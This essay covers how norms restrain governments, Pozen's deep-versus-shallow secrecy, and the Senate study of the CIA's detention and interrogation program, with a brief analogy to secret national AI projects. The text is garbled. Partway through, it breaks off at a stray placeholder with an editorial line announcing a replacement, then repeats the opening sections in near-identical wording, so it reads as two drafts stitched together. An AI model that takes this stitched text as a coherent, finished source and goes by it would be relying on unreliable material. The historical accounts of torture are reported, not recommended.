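# Secrecy and norm violation in security programs, from CIA interrogation to national AI projects

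## How do norms restrain governments, and what does secrecy change?

Between 2002 and 2007 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly held and abused prisoners it suspected of terrorism, although a treaty, a criminal statute and long-standing American policy all forbade torture. Lawyers, inspectors, legislators and judges were responsible for enforcing that prohibition, but official secrecy denied them much of the information they needed. The episode raises a general question in law and political science about whether rules of conduct still hold inside an organization whose work outsiders may not see. The same question would arise with a secret national AI project, meaning a state-run or state-directed effort to build the most capable AI systems while keeping its existence, methods or results classified.

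### How a prohibition takes hold

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that people feel obliged to follow and expect others to criticize them for breaking. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the legal scholar Harold Koh (1999) distinguishes four relations between rules and conduct. Conduct may match a rule by coincidence. People may conform to the rule, which for Koh means following it when convenient. They may comply, to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. Or they may obey, because they have adopted the rule as one of their own values. A driver who slows from 100 to 60 miles an hour at the sight of a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit with nobody around is obeying. Obedience matters most for secret programs, because outsiders can rarely see whether they follow the rules.

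A state internalizes an outside rule when the rule becomes part of its law, its routines and its officials' own sense of what is acceptable. Koh's theory of how this happens, which he calls transnational legal process, has three steps: interaction, interpretation and internalization. He illustrates them with the American law on torture.

Interaction began when private human rights lawyers took foreign officials to American courts. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), Paraguayan victims sued a Paraguayan official under the Alien Tort Statute, a little-known eighteenth-century law. Interpretation followed when the court held that victims of official torture abroad could claim damages in the United States, and a string of later courts ruled that torture violated American as well as international law. Internalization came when Congress drew on these rulings to pass the Torture Victim Protection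 Act of 1992. Koh says that drafting and passing the Act helped persuade skeptical officials under the first President Bush to accept the UN Convention against Torture. The dates fit his sequence only loosely, since the Senate had already consented to the Convention in 1990. The United States completed ratification in 1994, the same year Congress made torture abroad a federal crime.

Much internalization happens at lower levels of government, within agencies. They assign lawyers to check policy against the law, write procedures, and form habits that make violations awkward. In one of Koh's examples, the Coast Guard stopped a boat of Haitian refugees ten miles off Florida in November 1992 and began planning to return them to Haiti, as US policy then prescribed for refugees found on the high seas. But a presidential proclamation had extended American waters from three miles to twelve. A senior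 Justice Department official learned of a 1988 opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The Coast Guard then consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore without a court having to order it.

The United States, then, had internalized the prohibition of torture well before 2002, as measured by its statutes and treaties. But internalization may not secure obedience, and Koh himself concedes that the process works only sporadically. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, Lucrecia García Iommi (2019) disputes an influential model by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which compliance with an internalized norm becomes almost automatic. She argues that people continue to contest such a norm, especially how it applies, and that it can also regress. She applies both her account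 and theirs to the prohibition of torture. If she is right, officials can affirm the prohibition and still deny that it covers what they are doing, and whether they comply then depends a good deal on who is present to disagree.

### What holds an individual official back

Koh explains why states come to obey. He does not list what stands between one official and one violation, but his account suggests much of such a list:

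1. Officials expect to justify themselves. Somebody will ask why the act was lawful, and they will need an answer.
2. Opponents can learn of the conduct, whether they sit in a court, a legislature, a newspaper, a rival agency or a foreign government.
3. Several parties argue over what the rule means, so that those who want the act done cannot settle the meaning alone.
4. Violation carries a cost, such as prosecution, dismissal, disgrace or the loss of an ally.
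5. Staff refuse, because they have taken the rule as their own or because their agency's routines forbid the act.

The argument over what a norm means is the interpretation step in Koh's theory, and refusal follows closely from his account of obedience and bureaucratic habit. He also observes that decision-makers come to avoid acts that others in their own country would see as unlawful, which is close to expecting to have to justify oneself. Cost belongs more to the rival theories he reviews, which explain compliance by power and self-interest, though he grants that all of them contribute to compliance. Koh's theory doesn't include the requirement that opponents find out about the conduct. He could take it for granted because his main examples (landmines, the return of refugees, apartheid) concern conduct that outsiders already knew about.

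Secrecy weakens some of these restraints more than others, though this too is an inference and not Koh's claim. If no information leaves a program, opponents cannot learn of it, and most of the punishment disappears as well, because courts, voters and allies cannot punish what they have never heard of. Superiors could still punish a subordinate, but in an authorized program they gave the order.

The argument over meaning survives secrecy more easily because it requires only people with different duties, who need not be members of the public. The Haitian boat came ashore because three parts of one government talked to each other. That kind of argument can continue when the State and Justice Departments share a secret, but not when one agency shares it with one sympathetic lawyer. Officials' expectation of having to justify themselves depends on how long they think the secret will last. An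 official who expects it to last five years still has reason to prepare a defense, but one who expects it to outlast his career has much less.

People can refuse to take part in even a completely secret program, since they need only recognize that what they are asked to do is wrong and decline. But secrecy makes refusal harder. A worker who sees one fragment of a program may not recognize what the whole is for. Someone whose superiors assure her that an act is lawful cannot ask an outside lawyer whether they are right. And when one person refuses, the next person asked may never hear of it.

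Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who headed the OLC in 2003 and 2004, argues that scrutiny by the press, experts, legislators and courts forces officials to explain why their actions are lawful and to correct mistakes. As an example of what can happen without that scrutiny, he cites a Nixon-era plan for secret domestic surveillance. When the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, testified about the plan to a Senate inquiry in 1975, he said that legality ["never entered into the discussion"]. Goldsmith adds that the law had scarcely touched the agency until the reforms of that decade. The testimony is therefore hard to treat as evidence about secrecy alone, because the NSA at the time lacked both outside scrutiny and the internal legal routines that Koh describes.

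### How American secrecy works

Classification is the official restriction of information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Presidents set the rules by published executive order. The orders of 2003 and 2009 both use three levels, based on how much disclosure could harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Both orders forbid officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. In *Deep Secrecy*, David Pozen (2010) cites an official count of 23.4 million classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time.

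A compartment is a restriction that gives only named people access to a program. Even the highest clearance is not enough on its own. Officials "read in" each newcomer, who typically signs a promise not to disclose what they learn. The government classifies even the existence and purpose of some programs, which officials call "unacknowledged" or "black" programs.

The National Security Act defines covert action as operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its own role. The president must approve each operation in a written document called a finding, which may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The president must also report each finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, generally before the operation starts.

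In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests, the Act lets the president limit the report to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees. Since 2010 the law has required the president to tell the other committee members that such a report exists and to give them a general description of it. Before that change, most members of the committees responsible for overseeing the CIA could be unaware that the report existed.

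Governments have good reasons to keep some things secret, and Pozen sets out four. Secrecy denies enemies information they could use to do harm or defeat a policy, and it protects the people and methods that gather intelligence. It lets officials think aloud, change their minds and negotiate without posturing for the public. It protects the privacy of the many people the state holds records on. And a blanket rule of secrecy can be cheaper to administer than deciding on each document separately. Goldsmith, who regards secret NSA activity as presumptively suspect, insists that most of it must stay secret because surveillance techniques are fragile and public scrutiny would reveal them to adversaries.

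Pozen weighs this against the familiar costs of secrecy. It shuts out criticism, so even honest officials make worse policy, and it gives dishonest officials room for abuse. His own contribution is to ask how well hidden a secret's existence is.

### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is deep when outsiders do not know it exists, and shallow when they know something is being withheld. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. Pozen adapts it to the state, where many people keep a secret and many others have a claim to know it. Depth then becomes a matter of degree, and he proposes measuring it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it.

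Suppose an army tests a new sedative on its own soldiers without telling them, in a country whose law requires consent. Twelve officers know. If two hundred knew, the secret would be shallower, because more people could let something slip and outsiders would have more scraps of information to piece together.

The number of people who know a secret is the crudest measure of its depth, though. The twelve officers all serve in one medical unit, under one commander, and share much the same outlook. Telling a single lawyer from the justice ministry, whose duty is to enforce the consent law, would make the secret much shallower than telling a thirteenth officer would. Pozen gives the example of an imagined CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, where telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might be enough to stop the plot.

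Now suppose the army announces that it is running classified drug trials and gives no details. Soldiers can ask whether they are in one, and legislators can demand to see the consent forms. Before the announcement, neither group knew there was anything to ask about. Similarly, *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post on the blog Unredacted, points out that people can hardly use the Freedom of Information Act to request federal records that they do not know exist.

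Announcing the trial before the first dose can change what happens, but if the announcement comes the day after the last dose, Pozen would still count the trial as a deep secret, because it would be too late for anyone to influence it.

Everybody knows that armies conduct medical research, so a defender of the trial could say that it was never a deep secret. Pozen admits that he has no general solution to this problem. He partly answers it by asking whether people had meaningful notice of the kind of conduct involved. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to choose bombing targets in secret, but they had no reason to expect radiation experiments on human subjects.

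The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser ties a similar distinction to the law. "Macro-Transparency" placeholder

*The draft above broke off at a stray placeholder. The complete section below replaces it.*

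## How do norms restrain governments, and what does secrecy change?

Between 2002 and 2007 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly held and abused prisoners whom it suspected of terrorism, although a treaty, a criminal statute and long-standing American policy all forbade torture. Lawyers, inspectors, legislators and judges were responsible for enforcing that prohibition, but official secrecy denied them much of the information they needed. The episode raises a general question in law and political science about whether rules of conduct still hold inside an organization whose work outsiders are not allowed to see. The same question would arise for a secret national AI project, meaning a state-run or state-directed effort to build the most capable AI systems, with its existence, methods or results classified.

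### How a prohibition takes hold

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that people feel obliged to follow and expect others to criticize them for breaking. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the legal scholar Harold Koh (1999) distinguishes four relations between a rule and what people do. Their conduct may match the rule by coincidence. They may conform to it, following it when convenient. They may comply, to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. Or they may obey, because they have made the rule part of their own values. A driver who brakes from 100 to 60 miles an hour at the sight of a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit with nobody around is obeying. For secret programs, obedience is the relation that matters, because few outsiders can see a violation and penalize it.

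Internalization is the process by which an outside rule becomes part of a state's law, its routines and its officials' own sense of what is acceptable. Koh's theory of how states internalize rules, transnational legal process, has three steps: interaction, interpretation and internalization. He illustrates them with American law on torture.

Interaction began when private human rights lawyers took foreign officials to American courts. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), Paraguayan victims sued a Paraguayan official under the Alien Tort Statute, a little-known eighteenth-century law. In the resulting interpretation, the court held that victims of official torture abroad could claim damages in the United States, and a series of later courts ruled that torture violated American as well as international law. Internalization followed when Congress drew on these rulings to pass the Torture Victim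 Protection Act of 1992. Koh argues that drafting and passing the Act helped persuade skeptical officials under the first President Bush to accept the UN Convention against Torture. The dates fit his sequence only loosely, since the Senate had already consented to the Convention in 1990. The United States completed ratification in 1994, the same year Congress made torture abroad a federal crime.

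Much internalization happens lower down, within agencies. They assign lawyers to check policy against the law, write procedures, and develop habits that make violations awkward. In one of Koh's examples, the Coast Guard stopped a boat of Haitian refugees ten miles off Florida in November 1992 and began planning to send them back to Haiti, as US policy then prescribed for refugees on the high seas. But a presidential proclamation had extended American waters from three miles to twelve. A senior Justice Department official learned of a 1988 opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The Coast Guard then consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore without a court order.

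Measured by statutes and treaties, then, the United States had internalized the prohibition of torture well before 2002. But internalization may not secure obedience, and Koh himself concedes that the process works only sporadically. In *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019), Lucrecia García Iommi argues that people go on contesting an internalized norm, especially how it applies, and that the norm can also regress. She disputes an influential model by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which compliance with such a norm becomes almost automatic, and applies both accounts to the prohibition of torture. If she is right, officials can affirm the prohibition and still deny that it covers what they are doing, so a good deal depends on who is present to disagree.

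### What holds an individual official back

Koh explains why states come to obey. He does not list what stands between one official and one violation, but his account suggests much of such a list:

1. Officials expect to justify themselves. Somebody will ask why the act was lawful, and they will need an answer.
2. Opponents can learn of the conduct, whether they sit in a court, a legislature, a newspaper, a rival agency or a foreign government.
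3. Several parties argue over what the rule means, so that those who want the act done cannot settle the meaning alone.
4. Violation carries a cost, such as prosecution, dismissal, disgrace or the loss of an ally.
5. Staff refuse, because they have taken the rule as their own or because their agency's routines forbid the act.

The argument over what a norm means is Koh's interpretation step, and refusal follows closely from his account of obedience and bureaucratic habit. He also observes that decision-makers come to avoid acts that others at home would see as unlawful, which is similar to expecting to have to justify themselves. The idea that governments suffer for violating norms belongs more to the rival theories he reviews that explain compliance by power and self-interest, though he grants that all of them contribute. The need for opponents to find out is an addition to his theory. Koh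 could take it for granted because his main examples (landmines, the return of refugees, apartheid) concern conduct that outsiders already knew about.

Secrecy weakens some of these restraints more than others, though this too is an inference and not Koh's claim. If no information leaves a program, opponents cannot learn of it, and most of the threat of punishment disappears as well, because courts, voters and allies cannot punish what they do not know about. Superiors could still punish a subordinate, but in an authorized program they gave the order.

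Argument over what a norm means survives secrecy better. It requires people with different duties, who need not be members of the public. The Haitian boat came ashore because three parts of one government talked to each other. This kind of argument can continue when the State and Justice Departments share a secret, but not when one agency shares it only with a sympathetic lawyer. Whether officials expect to have to justify themselves depends on how long they think the secret will last. An official who thinks it will last five years still has reason to prepare a defense, but one who thinks it will outlast his career has much less.

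A person can refuse an order even under complete secrecy, since she only has to recognize it as wrong and decline. But secrecy makes refusal less likely. A worker who sees one fragment of a program may not recognize its purpose. Someone whose superiors assure her that an act is lawful cannot ask an outside lawyer. And when one person refuses, the next person given the order may never hear of it.

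Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who headed the OLC in 2003 and 2004, argues that scrutiny by the press, experts, legislators and courts forces officials to explain why their actions are lawful and to correct mistakes. As an example of what can happen without it, he cites 1975 testimony to a Senate inquiry by the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Asked about a Nixon-era plan for secret domestic surveillance, the deputy director said that questions of legality "never entered into the discussion". Goldsmith adds that until the reforms of that decade the law had not touched the agency. The testimony is therefore hard to read as evidence about secrecy alone, because the NSA of those years lacked both outside scrutiny and the internal legal routines that Koh describes.

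### How American secrecy works

Classification is the official restriction of information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Presidents set the rules by published executive order. The orders of 2003 and 2009 both use three levels, based on the harm disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Both orders forbid officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) cites an official count of 23.4 million classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time.

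Only named people may have access to a compartmented program, so even the highest security clearance is not enough on its own. Officials "read in" each newcomer, who typically signs a nondisclosure agreement. The government classifies even the existence and purpose of some programs, which officials call "unacknowledged" or "black".

The National Security Act sets separate rules for covert action, which it defines as operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each operation in a written document called a finding, which may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The president must also report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, generally before the operation starts.

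In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests, the Act lets the president limit the report to the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees, a group known as the Gang of Eight. Since 2010 the law has required the president to tell the other committee members that the report exists and to give them a general description of it. Before then, most committee members could be unaware that there was a report to ask about.

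Pozen gives four good reasons for a government to keep some information secret. Secrecy keeps enemies from getting information they would use to do harm or defeat a policy, and it protects the people and methods that gather intelligence. It lets officials think aloud, change their minds and negotiate without performing for an audience. It protects the privacy of the many people in state records. And a blanket rule of secrecy can take fewer resources to administer than deciding on each document. Goldsmith regards secret NSA activity as presumptively suspect but insists that most of it must stay secret, because surveillance techniques are fragile and public scrutiny would reveal them to adversaries.

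Pozen weighs these four arguments against the familiar harms of secrecy. Secrecy shuts out criticism, so even honest officials make worse policy, and it gives dishonest ones room for abuse. He finds the arguments much harder to apply to secrets whose existence officials conceal.

### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is deep when outsiders do not know it exists, and shallow when they know that officials are withholding something. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. Pozen adapts it to the state, where many different people keep a secret and many others have a claim to know it. He treats depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it.

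Suppose an army tests a new sedative on its own soldiers without telling them, in a country whose law requires consent, and twelve officers know about it. If two hundred knew, the secret would be shallower, because more people could let something slip and outsiders would have more information to piece together.

The number of people who know is the crudest of the measures, though. The twelve officers all serve in one medical unit, under one commander, and share much the same outlook. Adding a single lawyer from the justice ministry, whose duty is to enforce the consent law, would make the secret much shallower than adding a thirteenth officer would. Pozen gives the example of an imagined CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, where telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome.

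If the army announced that it was running classified drug trials but gave no details, soldiers could ask whether they were in one, and legislators could demand to see the consent forms. Before the announcement, neither group would have known to ask. Users of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request federal records, face the same obstacle. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people can hardly request records they do not know exist.

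The announcement can change what happens if it comes before the first dose. If it comes the day after the last dose, the trial still counts as a deep secret on Pozen's reasoning, because it is too late for anyone to influence it.

A defender of the trial could claim that it was never a deep secret, because everybody knows that armies conduct medical research. Pozen admits that he has no general solution to this problem. His partial answer is to ask whether people had meaningful notice of this kind of conduct. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to choose bombing targets in secret, but they had no reason to expect radiation experiments on human subjects.

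Heidi Kitrosser (2007), in *"Macro-Transparency" as Structural Directive*, ties a similar distinction to the US Constitution. She argues that it lets the executive carry out laws in secret, which she calls micro-secrecy, as long as its actions trace back to laws the public knows. In the army's case, a published statute might permit classified drug trials on soldiers who consent. Withholding the drug's name would then be micro-secrecy. Secretly dropping the consent requirement would create what Kitrosser (2010), in *Supremely Opaque?*, calls a macro-secret, which Congress, the courts and the public cannot even try to check because they don't know it exists. She sees duties to report to the intelligence committees as a main safeguard, since without them little would stop the executive from turning permitted micro-secrecy into forbidden macro-secrecy.

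Jenny-Brooke Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, doubts that making a secret shallow achieves as much as this suggests. Officials can release only the facts that flatter the policy. Outsiders often cannot judge whether a policy is legal without knowing how officials carry it out, and those details stay hidden. Many American courts, ruling on requests for records, have also held that the illegality of conduct does not affect whether the government may keep it secret. Soldiers who learned of the sedative trials could therefore sue for the files and lose without the judge considering whether the army had broken the consent law.

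## What did the CIA program do, and how reliable is the account of it?

The law against torture was already strict and specific in 2001. The UN Convention against Torture rules out any appeal to "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, as Senator Susan Collins points out in the *Additional Views* (2014) of Senator John Rockefeller and five colleagues. The federal statute on torture abroad makes it a crime for an official to commit an act specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering on someone in his custody. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies.

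Before 2001, American courts and military tribunals had also punished water torture several times, though unevenly. In 1902 an Army court-martial convicted Major Edwin Glenn of using the "water cure" on a Filipino town official, but only fined him fifty dollars and suspended him from command for a month. In 1947 an American military commission sentenced Yukio Asano, who had worked at a Japanese prison camp, to fifteen years' hard labor for abuses that included water torture. In 1983 federal prosecutors won convictions against a Texas sheriff and his deputies, who had used it to force confessions.

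The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the main public source on the program, quotes the CIA's earlier statements to Congress rejecting abusive interrogation. In 1988 the head of CIA operations testified that the agency had rejected physical abuse because it was wrong and because it had "historically proven to be ineffective". In January 1989 the CIA wrote to the committee that inhumane techniques "do not produce intelligence and will probably result in false answers". An operations handbook that the agency updated on 9 October 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks, still ruled out torture, cruel treatment and prolonged detention without charge or trial.

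These statements rejected methods the CIA itself had once used. Its 1963 interrogation manual had recommended solitary confinement, threats, pain and sensory deprivation. From 1964 to 1967 it had imprisoned a Soviet defector, Yuri Nosenko, in a specially built cell and subjected him to some of these methods. A former officer who investigated the case told a House committee in 1978 that he found it an "abomination". García Iommi's warning that an internalized norm can regress fits the CIA well, because the agency had abandoned coercive methods within living memory.

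### From detention to coercion

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a Memorandum of Notification, a document that adds to the president's existing covert action authorities. It let the CIA secretly capture and detain people who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans and American interests, or who were planning terrorist activities. It did not mention interrogation.

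CIA officials at first planned something close to ordinary imprisonment. Headquarters told its stations in September that any detention site would have to meet US standards for prisoners of war, and in November that it would have to meet US prison standards. According to an internal memorandum, a US military base abroad was the best option, and in a foreign country the risk of exposure would grow the longer the CIA held anyone. But in November CIA lawyers were already drafting a paper on whether officials who tortured to save lives could use necessity as a legal defense.

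The plan changed in late March 2002, when the CIA was about to capture Abu Zubaydah, whom it suspected of a senior role in al-Qaeda. If the government had held him at a military base, it would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors the treatment of wartime prisoners. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA proposed a secret site in a country it had not previously considered, partly to avoid declaring him, and the president approved it the same day. In Pozen's terms, officials chose a deep secret over a shallow one, because at a base the Red Cross would have known that the prisoner existed even if it learned nothing of his interrogation. Officials made this choice months before anyone approved a coercive technique.

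FBI agents questioned Abu Zubaydah first, while he was in hospital with a bullet wound. The CIA later kept him in isolation for 47 days without asking him anything. By July, its officers had concluded that he should stay "incommunicado for the remainder of his life".

Two psychologists working under contract drew up the CIA's interrogation methods. Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for capture by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions, and they based the methods on the treatment its students undergo. Neither had conducted an interrogation. The CIA later replied that their years at the school and research on captivity were the closest experience available to it. Their company eventually received $81 million from the agency. The Justice Department approved ten of the methods on 1 August 2002, and the CIA called them "enhanced interrogation techniques".

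Interrogators slapped prisoners, slammed them against walls and kept them naked. They kept some awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in painful positions. They often combined these methods and repeated them for days or weeks. In waterboarding, an interrogator pours water over a cloth on the face of a man strapped to a board, so that he cannot breathe. The CIA did this to three men. One of them, Abu Zubaydah, once became unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth. The CIA waterboarded another, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times.

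Some treatment went beyond the approved list. Officers put prisoners in baths of ice water and subjected at least five to rectal rehydration or feeding without a documented medical need. They threatened to harm the families of at least three. One interrogator told a prisoner that no judge would ever hear his case because "we can never let the world know what I have done to you". He evidently expected the secret to last and used that expectation to frighten the prisoner, though one officer's threat doesn't prove anything about policy.

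### The death at COBALT and the totals

In September 2002 the CIA opened a second site, which the Senate committee calls COBALT. More than half of the program's known prisoners passed through it. Staff kept them constantly shackled in complete darkness, with loud music or noise and a bucket for waste. The CIA put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge. In November a prisoner named Gul Rahman died there of suspected hypothermia after the CIA had left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor.

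In its formal response to the committee, the CIA (2013) conceded that its leaders were wrong to hold nobody formally accountable for his death. They had overturned a recommendation to punish the junior officer and then failed to examine the responsibility of more senior officers. The response also describes the death as a turning point. The agency put all its sites under one office in December 2002 and issued its first guidelines in January 2003. The CIA argues that the committee unfairly judged the whole program by its early months.

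This complaint is partly right, since the worst of the documented improvisation came early. But only 40 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody when the guidelines appeared, and the CIA waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed after that. In December 2003, officers in one country reported the "unsettling discovery" that they were holding a number of people about whom they knew very little. The CIA concedes that it never brought COBALT up to the standard of its other sites.

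The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted at least 119 prisoners. At least 113 arrived by the end of 2004, and only six afterwards. Interrogators used the CIA's techniques on at least 39 of the prisoners, and last did so in November 2007. The program had effectively ended by 2006, and President Obama formally closed it in January 2009.

At least 26 of the 119 detainees did not meet the standard for detention in the president's memorandum. They included a man with an intellectual disability, whom the CIA held to put pressure on a relative, and two people who had been CIA sources. Two more were held because a prisoner had invented accusations against them under coercion. The figure of 26 is conservative, because the committee counted only people whom the CIA had judged not to meet the standard and left out cases on which CIA officers disagreed. The CIA responded that the true number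 was "far fewer" but did not give a figure. It agreed that it had been too slow to release people and that most of the 26 cases had taken three to six months to resolve.

For years the CIA told Congress and the public that it had held fewer than a hundred people. When an internal review in late 2008 found at least 112, the officer who briefed Director Michael Hayden sent himself an email recording Hayden's instructions: "pick whatever date i needed to make that happen but the number is 98." The CIA later said that Hayden had not thought the discrepancy particularly significant, and that the program's known scale was about right with either figure. The committee's total may still be too low, because officers kept almost no detailed records at COBALT in 2002.

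### How the committee worked

The study came about because in 2005 the CIA had destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, 'Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. When senators asked about the tapes in December 2007, Hayden assured them that the cables sent at the time were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". After staff read the cables, the committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to examine the whole program.

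Committee staff spent more than three years reviewing over six million pages of cables, emails, memoranda and other records in a building that the CIA leased for the purpose. The committee left their full report of more than 6,700 pages classified. The public has only redacted versions of the findings and a 499-page summary. The White House withheld about 9,400 documents from the committee while it considered claiming executive privilege, and never answered the committee's requests for them.

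The committee's staff interviewed nobody. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, which it widened in August 2009, and the CIA would not compel employees to talk to the committee while they might face prosecution. The staff relied instead on records of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and the agency's oral history program. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the work soon after the Justice Department widened its investigation.

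In their dissent, *Minority Views* (2014), Chambliss, Burr and four other Republican senators object that the Justice Department closed its investigation before the committee finished. The dates support them, since the department ended the investigation on 30 August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December, and the staff kept revising the text until 2014. Collins, a Republican who did not sign the dissent, makes the same criticism. She notes that John Rizzo, the CIA's former top lawyer and one of the program's architects, said publicly that he would gladly have talked. A Senate inquiry into military detention had conducted 70 interviews.

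Interviews would matter more for some claims than for others. If a cable records that a prisoner gave a name on a certain day, an interview years later is unlikely to change the date. But cables are poor evidence of what officials believed, and the study's strongest language concerns what the CIA knew when it made false statements. Senator Angus King, who voted to release the study, assumes that many officials believed their claims.

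Relying on the CIA's records could also make the program look better than it was. No cable describes Abu Zubaydah becoming unresponsive on the waterboard. The committee learned of it from emails by the agency's medical and legal staff. Recordings covering 21 hours, including two waterboarding sessions, were already missing when the inspector general reviewed the tapes. So Hayden's assurance about the cables was wrong about at least one serious incident, and there may be others that nobody wrote down.

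### The quarrel over effectiveness

Much of the public argument has been about whether the techniques worked. The committee traced the intelligence behind the 20 claimed successes, such as a plot stopped or a terrorist caught, that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently. In some cases it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner had said during or after the techniques. In the rest, it found that the government already had the information from another source, or that the prisoner had given it before the CIA used the techniques on him. The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects.

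The CIA reviewed the same 20 cases and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It judged its statements consistently accurate in 11 cases. In four others it admitted errors or imprecise language that did not affect the main point, and in another four it found one isolated lapse each. In the remaining case, it conceded a repeated misstatement. The agency had claimed that interrogations helped stop an attack on the US consulate in Karachi, and President Bush had repeated the claim in a 2006 speech. The interrogations had actually revealed plotting that led the consulate to improve its security.

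Chambliss and colleagues read the same cables as the committee but disagree with it about whether the CIA's interrogation techniques led to the arrest of Jose Padilla, an American accused of planning a "dirty bomb" attack. Abu Zubaydah identified Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002. The committee held that the techniques had played no part, because the Justice Department did not approve them until August. But Chambliss and colleagues found that Abu Zubaydah had gone without sleep for 126.5 of the 136 hours before he identified Padilla. They count this as coercion and credit the techniques with the result.

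The dissenters have a good point about the facts of his sleeplessness. Their point also reflects badly on the CIA, though they do not draw this conclusion. If interrogators were already using these methods in April, they started more than three months before government lawyers approved them.

The two sides also disagree about whether to count information that only confirmed what the government already knew. The committee set it aside. The dissenters object that confirmation can show that an old report matters, and the CIA makes this argument about the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden. The CIA had heard of the courier before its prisoners discussed him, but says their information let it distinguish him from bin Laden's many other associates.

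The CIA now says it is "unknowable" whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information, and Collins agrees. King observes that while the program was running, CIA leaders never said this and instead told policymakers that ending it would cost lives. His criticism holds even if the techniques sometimes yielded something useful, because the CIA had justified them by claiming that it could not get the information any other way. The CIA's records cannot show what a prisoner would have said under different treatment, but Stephen Preston, the agency's general counsel when it wrote its response, told the Senate that they could show whether it already had a given piece of information before it used the techniques.

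The committee's summary goes too far in the other direction. It has good evidence that the CIA's advertised successes were exaggerated or false. Its broader finding, that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information, is harder to establish from the files. As Collins points out, the CIA began using the techniques on some prisoners so soon after capture that nobody can tell what those prisoners would have said otherwise. The dissenters' boldest claim, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Minority Report*, is that the "detention program saved lives". This is ambiguous, because holding and questioning prisoners could have saved lives even if waterboarding them did not.

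### The CIA's second opinion of itself

The CIA's response is less authoritative than its length suggests. Its reviewers concentrated on the 20 conclusions and the 20 cases, and said they could not check the whole study in the time available. They were also reviewing a draft. The CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) explains that the agency wrote its comments to inform a planned revision, and the committee then changed some of the passages that the CIA and the Republicans had criticized.

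The CIA had also begun an earlier internal review under Leon Panetta, its director from 2009 to 2011. Committee staff received drafts of this Panetta Review, apparently by mistake, on the computers they used at the CIA's building. Senator Mark Udall, in the same *Additional Views* as Rockefeller, reports that the review supported some of the committee's significant findings and acknowledged errors that the official response denied or minimized. Staff took a printed portion to the Senate to preserve it. The CIA then searched the committee's computers without telling the committee, and the CIA's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff for possible crimes.

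If Udall is right, the CIA privately conceded points that it disputed in public, and those concessions support the study's findings. But he had taken a side in the dispute, and when he wrote, the CIA had refused to give the committee a final copy. So his description is weaker evidence than the admissions in the CIA's signed response.

### Where the accounts agree, and where secrecy comes in

The CIA admits that it was unprepared to hold or question prisoners and that it detained people under a flawed reading of its authority. It also admits that officers used unauthorized methods and waterboarded prisoners more often than the agency had told the Justice Department. It acknowledges that it let contractors help judge the results of their own techniques, never properly evaluated those techniques, and too rarely held managers responsible.

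The Republican dissenters concentrated on eight of the committee's 20 conclusions, those about whether the program was effective and what the CIA told others, withheld or leaked. They wrote no section disputing the findings on brutality, prison conditions or the number of prisoners. That doesn't mean they agreed with those findings, but the main facts about what happened to the prisoners don't depend on trusting the Democratic majority.

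Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, writes in her foreword to the study that her personal conclusion is that the CIA tortured prisoners "under any common meaning of the term". Collins and King, who both criticize the way the committee worked, also conclude that some of the treatment was torture.

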